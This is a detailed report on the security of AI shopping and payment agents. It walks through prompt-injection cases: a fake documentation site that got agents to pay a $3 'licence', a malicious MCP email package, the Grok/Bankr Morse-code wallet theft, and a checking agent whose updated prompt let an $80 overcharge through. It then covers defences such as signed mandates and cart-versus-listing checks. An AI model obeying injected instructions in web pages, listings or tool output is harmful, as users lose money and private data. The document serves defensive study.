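In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a site that posed as documentation for a software library. It told coding agents they needed a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's isolated test, which used no real money and set no spending limit, 4 of 26 models paid.

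Zscaler also checked the scammer's crypto wallet and found only payments larger than $3. These may have come from earlier scams. This is evidence that agents did not pay in cryptocurrency, but they could have paid by card through a Stripe checkout page, whose records outsiders cannot see. Even a $3 payment would not prove that an agent had fallen for the scam, because the site made the same offer to human developers.

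Zscaler found another site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking crypto investments. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site in some conditions, but none did when also given the real site's content. This supports the earlier advice to give an agent a trusted address for each known merchant.

Zscaler's list of sites connected with the licence scam includes the running-shoe site that Palo Alto Networks reported in March. Ten of the listed sites have matching code repositories under one GitHub account, so counting each site as a separate attacker would overestimate the number of attackers.

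Secondary reports can also describe attempted fraud as if it had caused losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns that Zscaler found, but Zscaler's report does not identify any. The headline of Paganini's *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026) could give the same impression, although the only agents known to have paid were in Zscaler's test. Zscaler contributed to the confusion by describing its test results as "measurable real-world impact".

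Google looked at a much larger part of the web in a study published on April 23, 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Its Gemini model then classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Most matches came from harmless pages, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business or efforts to keep AI agents away, and the few that tried to steal data were crude.

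Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could amount to a small number of pages.

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint found ten new injections, whose aims included financial fraud and API key theft. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani said that the danger grows with the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarize pages is low-risk.

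Google's method cannot find every kind of hostile listing. A false claim that a cheaper pair of shoes has sold out, for example, contains none of the phrases Google searched for. Common Crawl also omits most social media, where the theft from Grok's wallet began.

#### The malicious email tool

Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on "postmark-mcp", a package that let AI assistants send email and was distributed through npm, a public software library. The first 15 versions worked normally. The next one, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, secretly sent the developer a copy of every outgoing email. Postmark, the email company the package impersonated, said it had no connection with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

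The developer deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation. This prevented new downloads but did not remove copies already installed. Koi advised users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing about 300 organizations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gave an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week. Download counts also include automated copies that nobody uses. Some real emails probably leaked, but no victim has been identified, so the case remains in the second grade.

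Checking each tool's description against a stored hash would not have caught this attack, because the attacker changed only the code. An operator also needs to pin the package to an exact version and review each update before installing it.

### Two confirmed losses

On October 27, 2025, a thief took 17,693 USDC (about $17,700) from users of 402bridge, a service built around x402 that moved tokens between blockchains. ForkLog's *402bridge loses over 17,000 USDC* (2025) calls it the first public theft linked to the x402 ecosystem. The theft affected more than 200 wallets, with an average loss of less than $90.

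Users had given 402bridge's contract permission to move their USDC, and the private key that controlled the contract was on a server connected to the internet. Someone obtained the key, transferred control of the contract to another address and took whatever USDC the users' permissions still allowed, without having to trick an agent. Of two security companies that commented, GoPlus blamed excessive permissions and SlowMist suggested that an insider may have been responsible. The 402bridge team notified the police and began an investigation, and outside experts told users to revoke their permissions.

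The broad permissions and the exposed key were weaknesses in 402bridge's own design. The 402bridge team said x402 required users to approve transactions that 402bridge's server then carried out. But Ling and colleagues explain that an x402 buyer's signature normally covers one payee and one amount. It doesn't give the seller continuing access to the rest of the buyer's money.

The second theft did involve manipulated AI output. Bankr lets people move crypto tokens by posting messages on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, including that of xAI's chatbot, Grok. On May 4, 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens.

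CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values them at roughly $150,000. Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds had been returned. The remaining 20% was still in dispute.

The evidence is stronger for the transfer than for how the attacker obtained it. The public blockchain records the payment, but the original post is gone, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) describes most of the sequence as having "reportedly" happened. The reports agree that the wallet held a Bankr membership token, and two add that the attacker had sent it there. The token apparently expanded what the wallet could do.

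To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of Bankr's software ignored Grok's replies, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger block. Bankr's founder also pointed wallet owners to existing controls, including a setting that stops Bankr from acting on replies posted on X.

Grok had only decoded a message, as many users might ask it to. A model trained to reject hostile commands might still have decoded it, because the harm came from the authority Bankr gave Grok's output. CryptoSlate recommends enforcing spending limits and lists of approved recipients in ordinary code outside the model.

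### What carries over to open protocols

In Guardio's test, the fake shop received the user's full card details. A restricted payment token would have given a thief less to steal, but the shop could still have charged for a watch it never intended to send. It could also have published a valid UCP profile on its own domain and signed its own cart. To stop the sale, someone would have had to notice the wrong seller, or the user's mandate would have needed a list of allowed payees that excluded the fake shop.

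The weakness in the Brave demonstration does not depend on the payment protocol. If an agent can read the user's email while it shops, a hostile product page might cause it to reveal private messages, whether it pays through AP2 or a normal checkout. Separating the shopping agent from the user's other accounts reduces this risk.

AP2 offers better protection against the failure at Bankr because a party that follows its rules requires a signed mandate and would not accept a public message as permission to pay. In the human-not-present flow, however, an attacker who manipulates the agent could still make it spend within the user's limits.

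The email package incident applies most directly to shopping agents, because they use MCP servers too. AP2's signatures would not reveal that a tool was secretly copying the customer's name, address or order. The 402bridge theft is relevant to AP2 as well as x402, because merchants, wallets and agents all have private keys to protect under AP2.

The page that sold running shoes directed agents to an ordinary payment page. An agent that could pay only through AP2 could not have completed that purchase, but one that also had a browser and a saved card could have, even if its operator advertised AP2 support. Anyone assessing a deployment therefore needs to check every way the agent can pay, including those outside the protocol.

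### Why there may be so few confirmed losses

Both confirmed losses involved cryptocurrency, perhaps partly because anyone can see transfers on a public blockchain, while only the companies involved can see most card payments. The public record is also skewed by who has a reason to report problems. Brave, which makes a competing browser, and Guardio, Koi, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which sell security products, have reasons to publicize weaknesses. A shop that has refunded a customer usually has little reason to announce it.

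Low use may explain why there are no known AP2 or UCP cases. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026, and Google opened its UCP-based Universal Cart to US shoppers only in October. Virtuals Protocol's Agent Commerce Protocol, a separate system, had handled a little over $3 million in payments between agents without escrow, according to an unaudited figure Mao and colleagues cite. If thieves had taken 0.1% of that, the loss would have been about $3,000, which could easily have escaped public notice.

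Low volume is a less convincing explanation in the case of browser agents, since CBS News reports that millions of Americans let agents make purchases. Testing this explanation would require companies to publish the number and value of agent purchases for each protocol, along with the losses. If low volume is the main reason, losses should rise roughly in line with purchases. Google's related explanation is that attackers had little incentive to target agents while the attacks were difficult and the agents unreliable. It expects this to change as agents improve and attackers automate their work. In that case, losses could grow faster than purchases.

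Many victims may also not realize that they were attacked. If an attack leads an agent to buy the more expensive of two suitable pairs of shoes, the customer still receives suitable shoes. A customer who loses money to a fake shop may report an ordinary scam without mentioning the agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes AP2's records as evidence for disputes, but they help only if somebody raises a dispute. They also cover the finished cart rather than every page the agent read, so the operator needs to keep copies of the listings.

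An operator could look for unnoticed attacks by reviewing a random sample of past purchases, including undisputed ones. Reviewers would check each seller and look for false claims in the saved listings. They could then rerun the agent without those claims to see whether its choice changed. If many manipulated purchases had drawn no complaints, poor detection would be an important reason why attacks go unreported.

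Finding undisclosed losses requires different evidence, because the companies already know about them. Stripe, for example, should be able to tell whether anyone paid for the fake $3 licence. A regulator or industry body could collect confidential reports from banks, payment companies and merchants and compare them with the public cases. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of banks warned about fraud through shopping agents in September 2026, but a warning does not show how many incidents have occurred.

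Safeguards have probably prevented some losses. Most models in Zscaler's test did not pay, and Comet sometimes refused to buy from Guardio's fake shop. The Bankr case allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the theft happened after the developers lost a block designed to prevent it. But it is only one case, and nobody knows how many people tried the same attack while the block was in place.

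Better evidence would come from logs that record how many attacks reached an agent and which control stopped each one. A low loss rate alone would not show that the controls worked, because the agents might have encountered few attacks. Operators could test the controls directly by placing harmless attacks in their own systems and counting how many got through.

If reviewers carefully audit n randomly chosen purchases and find no theft, the true theft rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For 10,000 purchases, that is 3 in 10,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level, an operator would have to examine about 300,000 purchases and find no theft.

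## Setting what the agent may buy, spend and access

Users of 402bridge lost money partly because they had given the service more access than a single transfer needed. Someone who delegates shopping to an agent must likewise decide what it may buy, how much it may spend and which accounts it may access. AP2 records purchase limits in open mandates, while OAuth handles access to the user's account with a merchant. Because the two are separate, a user can cap an agent at $120 per purchase and still let it read every past order.

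### How the user's limits become a signed mandate

Suppose again that a user wants the agent to buy size 10 running shoes for at most $120 when they are back in stock. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent asks for permission by drafting two open mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and passing them to the trusted surface, which shows them to the user. If the user consents, the trusted surface obtains the signed mandates and returns them to the agent, which stores them until it finds the shoes.

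The language model therefore drafts the limits that should contain it, and the user's main chance to catch a mistake is the approval screen.

AP2 offers two ways to sign. In the first, the trusted surface signs with the user's digital credential, which works with many agents and comes from an issuer that merchants and credential providers trust. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key. The user then needs no credential, but every merchant and credential provider must decide which agent companies to trust. AP2 requires these companies to prevent the agent from accessing the key, because an agent that could use it without the trusted surface could approve its own limits.

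The mandates use a signed format that lets the agent reveal only part of a list. If the user approves three shops, the signed text contains a separate hash for each, computed with random data so that nobody can guess the names. The agent shows a shop its own entry and keeps the other two private. The agent cannot hide the restriction itself, because the type of each constraint stays visible and a merchant must refuse if the agent reveals no approved shop.

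### What each field prevents

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* sets the limits on sellers and goods, and its *Payment Mandate* sets the limits on money. The table shows how the main fields might apply to the shoes.

| Field | Value for the shoes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type and version | Open mandate, version 1 | A verifier applying the wrong set of rules |
| Agent's public key | The key of this shopping agent | Someone else using a copied mandate |
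| Expiry | Friday | A purchase after the task should have ended |
| Allowed merchants and payees | Three named shops | A sale by an unapproved shop, or a payment to an unapproved payee |
| Line items | One pair, from a list of product IDs | A different product, a second pair or an extra item |
| Amount range | At most 12000 cents, in US dollars | A higher charge, or the same number in another currency |
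| Allowed payment instruments | One credit card | A charge to the user's other cards |
| Reference | A hash of the open Checkout Mandate | Use of this payment permission for another shopping task |
| Recurrence and budget | Not set, since the user wants one pair | Where set, repeat purchases beyond an agreed number or total |

The sample mandates in AP2's documents expire after one hour, but an agent that watches for stock from Monday to Friday needs a mandate that lasts several days. If the agent is manipulated, it can misuse its permission for that entire period.

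Some ordinary requests don't fit these fields. AP2 has no standard constraint for shoe size, delivery date or return policy. The line-items rule compares product IDs and ignores titles, so the agent must find the IDs of suitable size 10 shoes before the user signs. If a shop releases a new model on Wednesday, the agent cannot buy it under the existing mandate. The price limit applies to the final payment, so tax and delivery count toward the $120.

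Developers can define new constraints, such as a latest delivery date. A verifier that doesn't recognize a constraint must refuse the purchase. This is safer than ignoring the constraint, but an honest shop may lose a sale.

Developers also need to take care with units. Values in the amount range must be whole numbers of cents, but AP2's example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. AP2 doesn't state a unit for the budget, and its example is 1000.00. If an agent writes a $300 budget as 30000 cents and the credential provider reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $30,000. Both sides should agree on the unit and test it with a payment just above the limit.

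### Checking a purchase against the limits

On Wednesday night, a shop has the shoes again and signs a cart for $116.64. The agent signs closed mandates for this cart and sends them with the open ones, the Checkout Mandates to the merchant and the Payment Mandates to the credential provider. A card network may check the Payment Mandates too. Each party runs these checks in ordinary code:

1. It verifies the signatures and confirms that the key that signed the closed mandate is the one named in the open mandate.
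2. It uses a hash to confirm that the closed mandate belongs to this open mandate.
3. It confirms that the closed mandate repeats any value the open mandate had already fixed, such as the card.
4. It tests the purchase against each constraint and refuses if one fails or is unknown.
5. It returns a signed receipt that accepts the mandate or gives the reason for refusal.

The merchant must also confirm that the closed Checkout Mandate refers to the latest cart it signed. If a party cannot evaluate a constraint, the agent may ask the user to approve the cart directly.

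In AP2, the credential provider checks the constraints on the amount, payee and card. The merchant checks those on the line items, so the required check for unwanted goods falls to the party that a user may most need protection from. A dishonest merchant can add an item and skip the check. An investigator who repeated the merchant's checks in a dispute would find the mismatch, but only after the user had paid. The shopping agent's operator should therefore run the line-items check in its own code before the agent signs.

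### How a $50 camera came to cost $80

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a purchase in which every signature was valid but the user paid 60% more than their limit. The user asked for one camera at no more than $50 and left the agent to buy it. The open mandate, however, allowed $50 to $80 and contained no list of payees, so when the credential provider received a Payment Mandate for $80, it had no reason under AP2 to refuse.

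The problem began before the user signed. One of the shopping system's several specialist agents compared draft mandates with the user's request. It was originally instructed to raise an alarm if an amount exceeded the user's limit or a requested restriction was missing. After a software update that changed only its prompt, it began to accept such deviations when the circumstances seemed to justify them.

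The merchant then stated in its terms that a $50 purchase might require authorization for up to $80 and that the payee would be chosen at checkout. The merchant's quote tool returned a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copied the range into the mandate, and the checking agent did not flag a problem. The approval screen presented the $80 ceiling and the missing payee restriction as allowing for adjustments at checkout. The user approved, and the merchant charged $80 for the same camera.

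| Stage | What the checker could see | Check that would have stopped the overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | A new prompt for the checking agent | Reject prompts outside an approved release, and enforce the alarm rule in ordinary code |
| Merchant's terms | A claim that the purchase needs $80 of authorization | Keep the text labelled as the merchant's, and never let it raise a limit |
| Quote tool | A range of $50 to $80, with no payee | Take the ceiling from the user's request, not from the quote |
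| Approval screen | A maximum of 8000 cents and no payee list | Refuse to sign a maximum above the user's $50 |
| Merchant's check | A valid mandate that matches the signed cart | None |
| Credential provider's check | A payment of $80 under an $80 limit | None |

Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed data format for the quote tool and a converter that enforces it. If the format required a payee, the converter would detect that the payee was missing, but it would still accept $80 because the amount is well-formed. To stop the overcharge, the converter would also have to treat the merchant's figure as a price rather than a limit.

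The check on the approval screen is the strongest because it works even if all the earlier ones fail. It needs a copy of the $50 limit that the language model cannot change. An operator could have the user type the maximum into an ordinary form field, and the trusted surface would then compare that amount with the draft. The screen should also show the exact maximum and state plainly that the mandate allows any payee.

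A payee list would not have prevented this loss, since the user would probably have approved the merchant that overcharged them. It would only have stopped the money from going to someone else. The $50 minimum didn't help the user either, because it would have made the credential provider refuse any lower price. The only price the mandate allowed was exactly $50.

### How far constraints limit the loss

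AP2 claims that its constraints keep the worst case "strictly bounded", which is true of spending if every party enforces them. A mandate for one purchase of at most $120 cannot cost the user more than that. If the user allows one such purchase a month, up to 12 times, the agent can spend at most $1,440, or less if the user sets a lower total budget.

The credential provider must track earlier purchases to enforce such a total. If the user's cards are with two credential providers, each sees only the payments it handles unless they share records.

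In the camera example, the spending limit was enforced, but it was $80 and the user wanted $50. A constraint caps the loss at the amount in the mandate, regardless of how that amount was set.

There may also be no constraints to enforce, as Louck and colleagues found in AP2's human-present sample agent. This matters less when the user is present, because they approve one exact cart and total.

Louck and colleagues also tested the two constraints that the human-not-present sample does fill in, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. They ran AP2's own code for both checks on purchases, made by 27 models, that false claims in listings had already corrupted.

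| What the false claim changed | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | The maximum rejected all of them |
| The contents, with an extra item at the same total | 597 | Both checks accepted all of them |
| The product, to a more expensive one | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, and a generous one would not |

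The results for payees and prices are strong evidence that the checks work when someone sets them well. Nearly all the models put the false payees, prices and extra items into the cart, so the models offered little protection. But Louck and colleagues applied the checks to recorded purchases, so the test doesn't show that a live deployment would run the checks or that an agent would fill them in correctly.

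The price test also set the maximum at the displayed price, with no room for tax or delivery. The inflated price was exactly 15% higher, so a limit that allowed an extra 15% for tax and delivery would have let all 534 purchases through. An agent can avoid this by getting a quote that includes tax and delivery before the user sets the limit.

The 597 extra items passed because neither check examines the cart's contents. AP2's line-items rule, which was not part of this test, requires every item in the cart to match an entry in the mandate, so a cart with one approved camera and one unapproved case would fail. The rule would not catch an accessory that the merchant bundles under the same product ID. The next section covers comparing the cart with the original listing, which catches other changes.

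Constraints don't determine which of several permitted products is the better buy. If a false claim leads the agent to choose a $119 pair of shoes over a $70 pair, and both are on the approved list, the purchase passes every check and the user spends $49 more than necessary. A dishonest seller can therefore gain roughly the difference between a fair price and the maximum the user allows. A lower maximum reduces that gain but makes the agent miss more honest offers.

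### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

According to the FIDO Alliance, Mastercard worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a format for records that combine the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The user first uses a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, to confirm that they intend to pay.

The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, sets out two modes that resemble AP2's. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final values and the agent only forwards the record. In autonomous mode, the user sets constraints, such as a racket and balls for under $300 from one named shop. The record then includes the agent's public key, and the agent adds another signed layer when it chooses the products and creates the checkout.

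In Verifiable Intent's autonomous mode, the user's constraints exist before the agent pays, so a bank could use them to refuse the payment. Louck and colleagues classify Verifiable Intent as dispute evidence that cannot prevent a bad purchase, which is too narrow a description of this mode. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that the record also lets merchants judge whether to ask for further confirmation.

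However, the record cannot correct a bad limit. In the camera example, it would show that the user had approved up to $80, which might help the merchant more than the user in a dispute. Mastercard's May 2026 report *Encoding trust* acknowledges that poorly defined rules can have unintended results and lists overly broad permissions among the new fraud risks. It does not settle who is liable when an agent stays within the formal terms of a mandate but does something the user did not think they had authorized.

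### Permission to use a shopping account

An agent may also request access to the user's account with a merchant. The August 2026 version of UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* distinguishes three levels of access. Anyone can browse a public catalogue. An agent that identifies itself can build a cart and check out as a guest. Only an agent with the user's access token can see saved addresses or the full order history. An agent buying only a pair of shoes can usually check out as a guest, so it has no account data for a hostile listing to steal.

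If the agent needs access to the user's account with the merchant, the scopes in its access token determine what it may do there. The merchant publishes a list of scopes, such as those for reading or managing orders. The agent's software requests only the scopes for functions it supports and plans to use. After signing in, the user sees a consent screen that the merchant controls, so a manipulated model cannot reword it.

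On every later request, the merchant checks who issued the token, which service it is for, which agent received it, when it expires and which scopes it includes. If a scope is missing, the merchant lists all the scopes the operation needs, and the agent asks the user to approve only the missing ones.

Google requires merchants that link accounts with its own shopping services to offer two scopes, one for reading orders and one for creating, updating and completing a checkout. It recommends a single consent screen for both, with wording such as "Allow Google to manage your checkout sessions". This wording is easy to read, but it doesn't mention past orders or make clear that Google may place new ones.

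The checkout scope also doesn't limit how much the agent spends. The standard scopes contain no amounts, so the same scope covers a $12 order and a $1,200 order. AP2 mandates can add a limit, but according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, UCP applies them only if both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support. Otherwise, any limit must come from another control on the payment.

UCP lets a merchant create a separate scope for completing a purchase, so that an agent with permission to build a cart needs further permission to buy the items in it. The merchant can also require a recent sign-in or a second proof of identity, for example for expensive orders. These options are not the default, so anyone assessing a deployment should ask which scopes the merchant has defined and read its consent screen.

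UCP also lets a merchant accept users who have already signed in with an outside identity provider. This saves users a sign-in but creates a risk if the merchant matches accounts by email address. A careless provider could confirm an address that a user doesn't control, which would give that user access to someone else's account. UCP advises merchants to make users sign in to the existing account before linking it to the outside identity.

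Users also need a way to end access. When a user unlinks an account, the agent's platform must revoke its token with the merchant. If an outside provider was involved, the platform should revoke access there too, because revoking one does not revoke the other.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

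A shopping agent can make the same mistake. A merchant has no right to see another customer's payment methods, but the agent may be able to request them. In the credential attack that Louck and colleagues tested, the model chose the right tool but gave it the wrong customer's email address, and the wallet answered because it trusted the agent.

The proposed remedy is to stop letting the model choose the customer. The agent sends only the current session's identifier, and the credential provider uses it to look up which user logged in. An ordinary access check that rejects requests for anyone else's account would also prevent the leak. Both are more reliable than instructing the model not to request other customers' accounts, because neither depends on how the model interprets a listing.

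In the payments platform studied by Aviv and colleagues, the credential provider also carried out restricted operations for a competing shop because the request arrived over a trusted connection. In addition to signed tool calls, the researchers recommend giving each caller a permission that covers only particular operations in one transaction, so that the credential provider can refuse a merchant that requests an operation reserved for another party.

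MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth. Authorization is optional in the June 2025 version of the specification, but a server that uses it must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass an agent's token on to another service. If a delivery-tracking tool forwarded the agent's token to a shop, the shop might treat the tool's requests as the agent's own, and the shop's records would not show who had made them. MCP's rules require the tool to use a separate token for the shop.

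MCP's security guidance describes another confused deputy problem. Some servers connect many agents to an outside service under one shared identity. Once the user has approved that identity for one agent, the service may skip the consent screen when a different agent connects. The server itself must therefore ask the user to approve each new agent.

These rules govern the connection between programs and do not stop a model from misusing a tool it has permission to use. An agent with permission to read orders could still reveal them after reading a hostile product page, so the most dependable protection is to withhold permissions the task does not need. MCP's authorization rules also don't cover servers that run on the user's computer. These servers typically take their credentials from local settings, and an operator has to restrict those credentials separately.

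### Narrow permissions and approval prompts

Narrow permissions can mean more approval screens, and people who see many of them may stop reading them, a problem often called consent fatigue. Most purchases by agents will probably involve an approval screen for some time. Mastercard cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries in which only 9% were open to letting an AI buy things independently, even within limits they had set.

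The best-known evidence on how people treat such screens comes from phones and browsers. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. A consent screen that lists technical scopes would probably do no better, which supports the plain wording that UCP and Google recommend.

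People don't ignore every warning, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70% of its warnings about faulty security certificates. The difference suggests that a warning's design and subject strongly affect whether people heed it. Neither study isolates the effect of repetition, and approving a purchase is a different task from installing an app, so the percentages don't apply to shopping agents.

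Louck and colleagues measured how often one rule for agent purchases would interrupt the user. The rule prompts the user if they have set no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. It flagged all 68 purchases in which a false claim had steered the agent to a more expensive product. They also tested it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It prompted the user for all 16 requests without a budget and for none of the 8 with one.

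The rule would interrupt every honest shopper who wants a better product and hasn't named a budget. The test counted prompts but did not measure whether people read them. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails if users approve automatically.

They also say that stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. But under their rule, the agent doesn't ask about a more expensive product if the user has set a budget, so anyone who manipulates the agent could raise the spending up to the limit without a prompt. With a budget of $120, a false claim could still move the agent from the $70 shoes to the $119 pair.

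How often an agent should ask for approval depends on how much harm one mistake could do. For routine purchases, a user can approve the shops, products and maximum spend once and let ordinary code enforce these limits. This replaces many prompts with one that deserves careful reading. A new payee, a higher maximum or access to another account is worth a separate prompt because it changes the limits.

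Such a prompt should show only what has changed. For the camera, it could have shown that the user's limit would rise from $50 to $80 and that the money could go to any seller. An operator can test whether its prompts work on consenting users, without real payments, by inserting an obvious mistake into a few prompts and counting how many people notice.

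## Checking the cart before it is paid for

A purchase can stay within every limit the user set and still differ from what the merchant displayed. The merchant writes the listing first and the cart later, and AP2's constraints check the cart only against the user's limits. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes signed mandates as strong evidence of the facts they contain, but not as proof that the cart matched the person's request.

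Ordinary code can compare the cart with the listing after the merchant returns the cart and before the user or agent signs anything. It is easy to refuse the cart at this point because no money has moved.

### Five checks on one cart

Suppose the user wants one pair of running shoes for at most $120, including tax and delivery. A shop lists a suitable pair at $98.00 and quotes $6.00 for delivery and 8% tax on the goods. The agent's software saves the listing and the quote. The shop then returns one of these two carts:

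| Line | Honest cart | Altered cart |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes, one pair | $98.00 | $98.00 |
| Shoe-care kit | Not in the cart | $7.00 |
| Delivery | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Tax at 8% of the goods | $7.84 | $8.40 |
| Total | $111.84 | $119.40 |

The software runs five checks in order:

1. Did the merchant display every product in the cart? The shoes pass. The kit fails because the shop never showed it.
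2. Does each product have its displayed price? The shoes still cost $98.00, so they pass.
3. Is the quantity what the user requested? One pair passes. The software takes this number from the user's request, because a merchant could write any number into a listing.
4. Will the money go to the merchant that displayed the shoes? Both carts name the same shop, so they pass.
5. Does the total equal the sum of the lines? The altered cart adds up to $119.40, so it passes too.

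The altered cart fails only the first check. It costs less than $120, so a credential provider that checks only the amount and the payee would accept it. A price of $104.00 for the shoes would fail the second check, and a total of $119.40 with the unaltered cart's line items would fail the fifth.

Merchants often can't calculate tax and delivery costs until they know the address. Software that saves only the search results would therefore reject honest merchants' carts, so it needs to save the quote as well. A dishonest merchant could still hide the extra $7 by quoting $13 for delivery from the start. The cart would match the quote, and only a tighter spending limit or a comparison with other merchants would reveal the overcharge.

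The first check would also miss the kit if it had appeared in the agent's search results, because the kit would then count as displayed. To catch it in that case, the software has to count all the items in the cart or apply AP2's line-items rule.

### What A-VIP catches

In September 2026, Louck and colleagues published A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), a program that runs beside the shopping agent and makes these comparisons. When the agent displays products, it saves a snapshot of each one's identifier, unit price and currency. A-VIP later compares the signed cart with that snapshot, so a merchant can't escape the check by editing the listing afterwards.

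When a cart contains goods from several merchants, A-VIP compares each line with the listing of the merchant that showed the item. On a marketplace, the payee must be the storefront that displayed the item. Tax, delivery and discounts must appear as separate lines. A-VIP also rejects a reused mandate, a mandate that stays valid for too long, and a second signed cart under the same approval.

A-VIP rejected all seven kinds of forged cart in the researchers' tests. It also catches the extra items that passed AP2's payee and amount checks in the test described earlier, because it compares the cart with the listing. Checking one cart takes about 0.04 milliseconds and does not use a language model.

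Louck and colleagues report no false positives for these checks, but their only direct evidence is 68 carts that matched their listings, none of which A-VIP rejected. With so few carts, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 5%. They argue that other honest carts will not raise false alarms either, because the checks do simple arithmetic on matching records. In real shops, the records may not always match. If a shop changes a price between search and checkout, the cart will no longer match the snapshot, and the agent will have to fetch the listing again.

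The snapshot also has to be accurate. Louck and colleagues assume an honest shopping agent, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the language model writes the snapshot, a hostile listing might cause it to record falsely that the shoe-care kit was displayed. Ordinary code should save the merchant's response before the model reads it.

A-VIP's cart checks cannot detect when a false claim has influenced the agent's choice of product. In each of the 68 carts, a false claim had led the agent to choose the more expensive of two products. A-VIP accepted all 68 because the merchant had displayed that product at that price.

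### Asking before the agent spends more

A-VIP handles these cases with the confirmation rule described in the last section. If the user has set no budget, the agent must ask before it buys anything more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a more expensive product where the user stated no budget, but none of the 8 where the user stated one.

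The perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how the rule would perform against other attacks, because every promoted product in the test cost more than the alternative, which is what triggers the rule. The 24 honest requests also don't show how often the rule would interrupt ordinary shopping, because the researchers chose cases in which the more expensive product was the right one.

The rule could produce many unnecessary prompts. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 purchases, the shopper wants a better product and states no budget, and that false claims influence another five. The rule would produce 205 prompts, and only five would concern an attack. Users who had approved dozens of harmless upgrades might well approve a harmful one too.

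Apart from extra spending within a stated budget, the rule misses two kinds of manipulation:

- A false claim can promote the cheapest product, or one that costs the same as the cheapest. The user may then get worse shoes without spending more.
- A merchant can bundle an unwanted accessory with the shoes under one product identifier. Louck and colleagues suggest that marketplaces forbid such bundles.

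The rule also depends on accurate catalogue data. In the tests, the false claims were in descriptive text, but a merchant could also mark its cheaper pair as sold out in the stock field. Software that relied on this field would then leave the pair out of the comparison. For an expensive purchase, the operator could get stock and price data from a second shop before deciding which product is the cheapest match.

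### Checking again just before payment

A correct cart can go out of date if an item sells out, a discount ends, or the user's mandate expires. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) proposes a final check immediately before the charge. The merchant's software compares the current price, stock, policies, checkout and mandate with the versions on which it based its approval.

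Sfiris tested this in seven scenarios. In each, the software approved an action, then Sfiris changed one relevant fact, such as the price or the return policy. Every time, the software refused to continue without a new decision. When Sfiris disabled individual safeguards, the predicted failures appeared, which is evidence that the safeguards had caused the refusals. The tests used only synthetic data and involved no live shop or payment provider.

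This check helps an honest merchant avoid acting on outdated information. A dishonest merchant can skip it, so the shopping agent still needs to compare the cart with the listing.

### Scanning text before the model reads it

The checks so far deal with the cart. Other defences try to stop hostile text from influencing the agent's choice. The simplest is a content scanner, usually a small model that reads each search result or web page and blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. An operator can add one without changing the agent.

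The choice of scanner matters a great deal. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen scanners on data from two simulated environments. τ-bench imitates customer service at a retailer and an airline, and AgentDojo covers email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Liu added malicious instructions to the product names in τ-bench, which a marketplace seller could write.

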